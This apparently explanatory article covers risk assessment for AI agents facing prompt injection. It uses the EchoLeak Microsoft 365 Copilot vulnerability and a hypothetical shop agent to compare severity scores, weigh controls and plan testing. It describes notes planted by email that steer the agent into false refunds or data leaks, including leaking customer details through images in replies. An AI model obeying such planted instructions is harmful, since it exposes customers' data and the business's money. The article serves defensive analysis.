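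Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the official record for EchoLeak, the attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data after a single email. The record gives it a severity score of 9.3, above the critical threshold of 9.0. The score reflects that an attacker could work over the network, needed no account and no action by the victim, and could obtain highly confidential data.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists the same flaw with a score of 7.5, which is high but not critical. The other score is higher because it is based on two assumptions that this one is not: that the attack affects systems beyond the vulnerable component, and that it lets the attacker change some data.

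Neither score depends on what a company's Copilot could read. A law firm with confidential merger documents and a café with a few lunch menus would see the same 9.3. CVSS has optional environmental metrics that a company can fill in for its own situation, but NVD doesn't supply them. The score also stayed at 9.3 after Microsoft fixed the flaw, although the expected loss from that attack would then have been close to zero.

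GCVE (2025) records another rating, made in June 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak but judged that an attacker could automate it. This information about attackers is closer to an estimate of A, though it doesn't include a number.

The shop's agent might never get a score, because all its tools work as designed and the danger comes from how the shop has combined them. OWASP is developing a scoring system for agents that addresses part of this problem. It starts with the technical severity of a flaw and raises it according to ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. These include the agent's ability to act without human checks and the power of its tools. The shop's agent would presumably score 1 for the first. The result is still a severity score and doesn't estimate how often attacks arrive.

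### If the probabilities are guesses, what use is the result?

The probabilities in such an assessment are mostly guesses, so the total may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The shop can still use it to choose controls, because it only needs to know whether each control saves more than it costs.

Suppose each control costs €500 a year. The narrower lookup saves €8,000, so it is worth having unless the shop has overestimated the loss from stolen records by a factor of 16 or more. Addressing replies only to the customer saves €50 when S is 1%, but the saving grows with the square of S, so this control pays for itself once S is above about 3.2%.

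The shop can test whether S is that high. If about 95 independent attacks in a row failed to steer the agent, a true success rate above 3.2% would be unlikely. A skilled attacker who adapts to the agent could still succeed more often.

### Missed channels and later changes

The total includes only the paths the analyst has found. The shop's first table omits a path through images, which its replies can contain because they are formatted emails. A planted note could make the agent add an image that leaks the customer's details when the customer opens the reply. Addressing the reply only to the customer wouldn't prevent this.

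The shop could look for such gaps by adding a fake customer to a test system, running attacks and watching for that customer's details in all outgoing traffic. It would also have to open the replies in an ordinary email program, since that program requests the image, not the shop's servers. This can reveal channels that nobody had listed, but only if one of the attacks uses them.

An assessment also goes out of date when the system changes. If the shop raised its refund limit from €200 to €2,000, the expected loss from false refunds that remains after the controls could rise from €100 to €1,000, even though the model was no easier to steer. OWASP describes a less obvious case, in which developers try a tool, replace it with a better one and leave the old one available to the agent.

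OpenAI recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new review. For the shop, these could include a new model, a higher refund limit and any update to a tool. Software can also compare the agent's current tools with the reviewed versions and block any that have changed, so that a new review doesn't depend on someone remembering to ask for it.

### What testing can and cannot repair

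Testing works best on controls that ordinary software enforces. If the payment system rejects a refund to the wrong card in a test, it should reject the same request whatever text the model has read. Testers still need to try unusual inputs, because the software can have bugs. The shop would have to repeat any test of the model itself whenever the model changed.

The shop can also replace some of its guesses with tests. It assumed that a planted note would stay in the file for 2,000 cases. To check this, it could add a harmless false note and count how many cases pass before an employee finds it. If employees found it after 200 cases, the expected loss from copied replies would fall by 90%. The shop could also make planted notes easier to trace by recording which email led to each note in the file.

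No test of the agent can show how many people will attack it next year, how much a customer's stolen address will cost the shop, or that the analyst has found every path. The shop should use software to block any known path that could cause a loss the shop couldn't survive, even if every test attack has failed.
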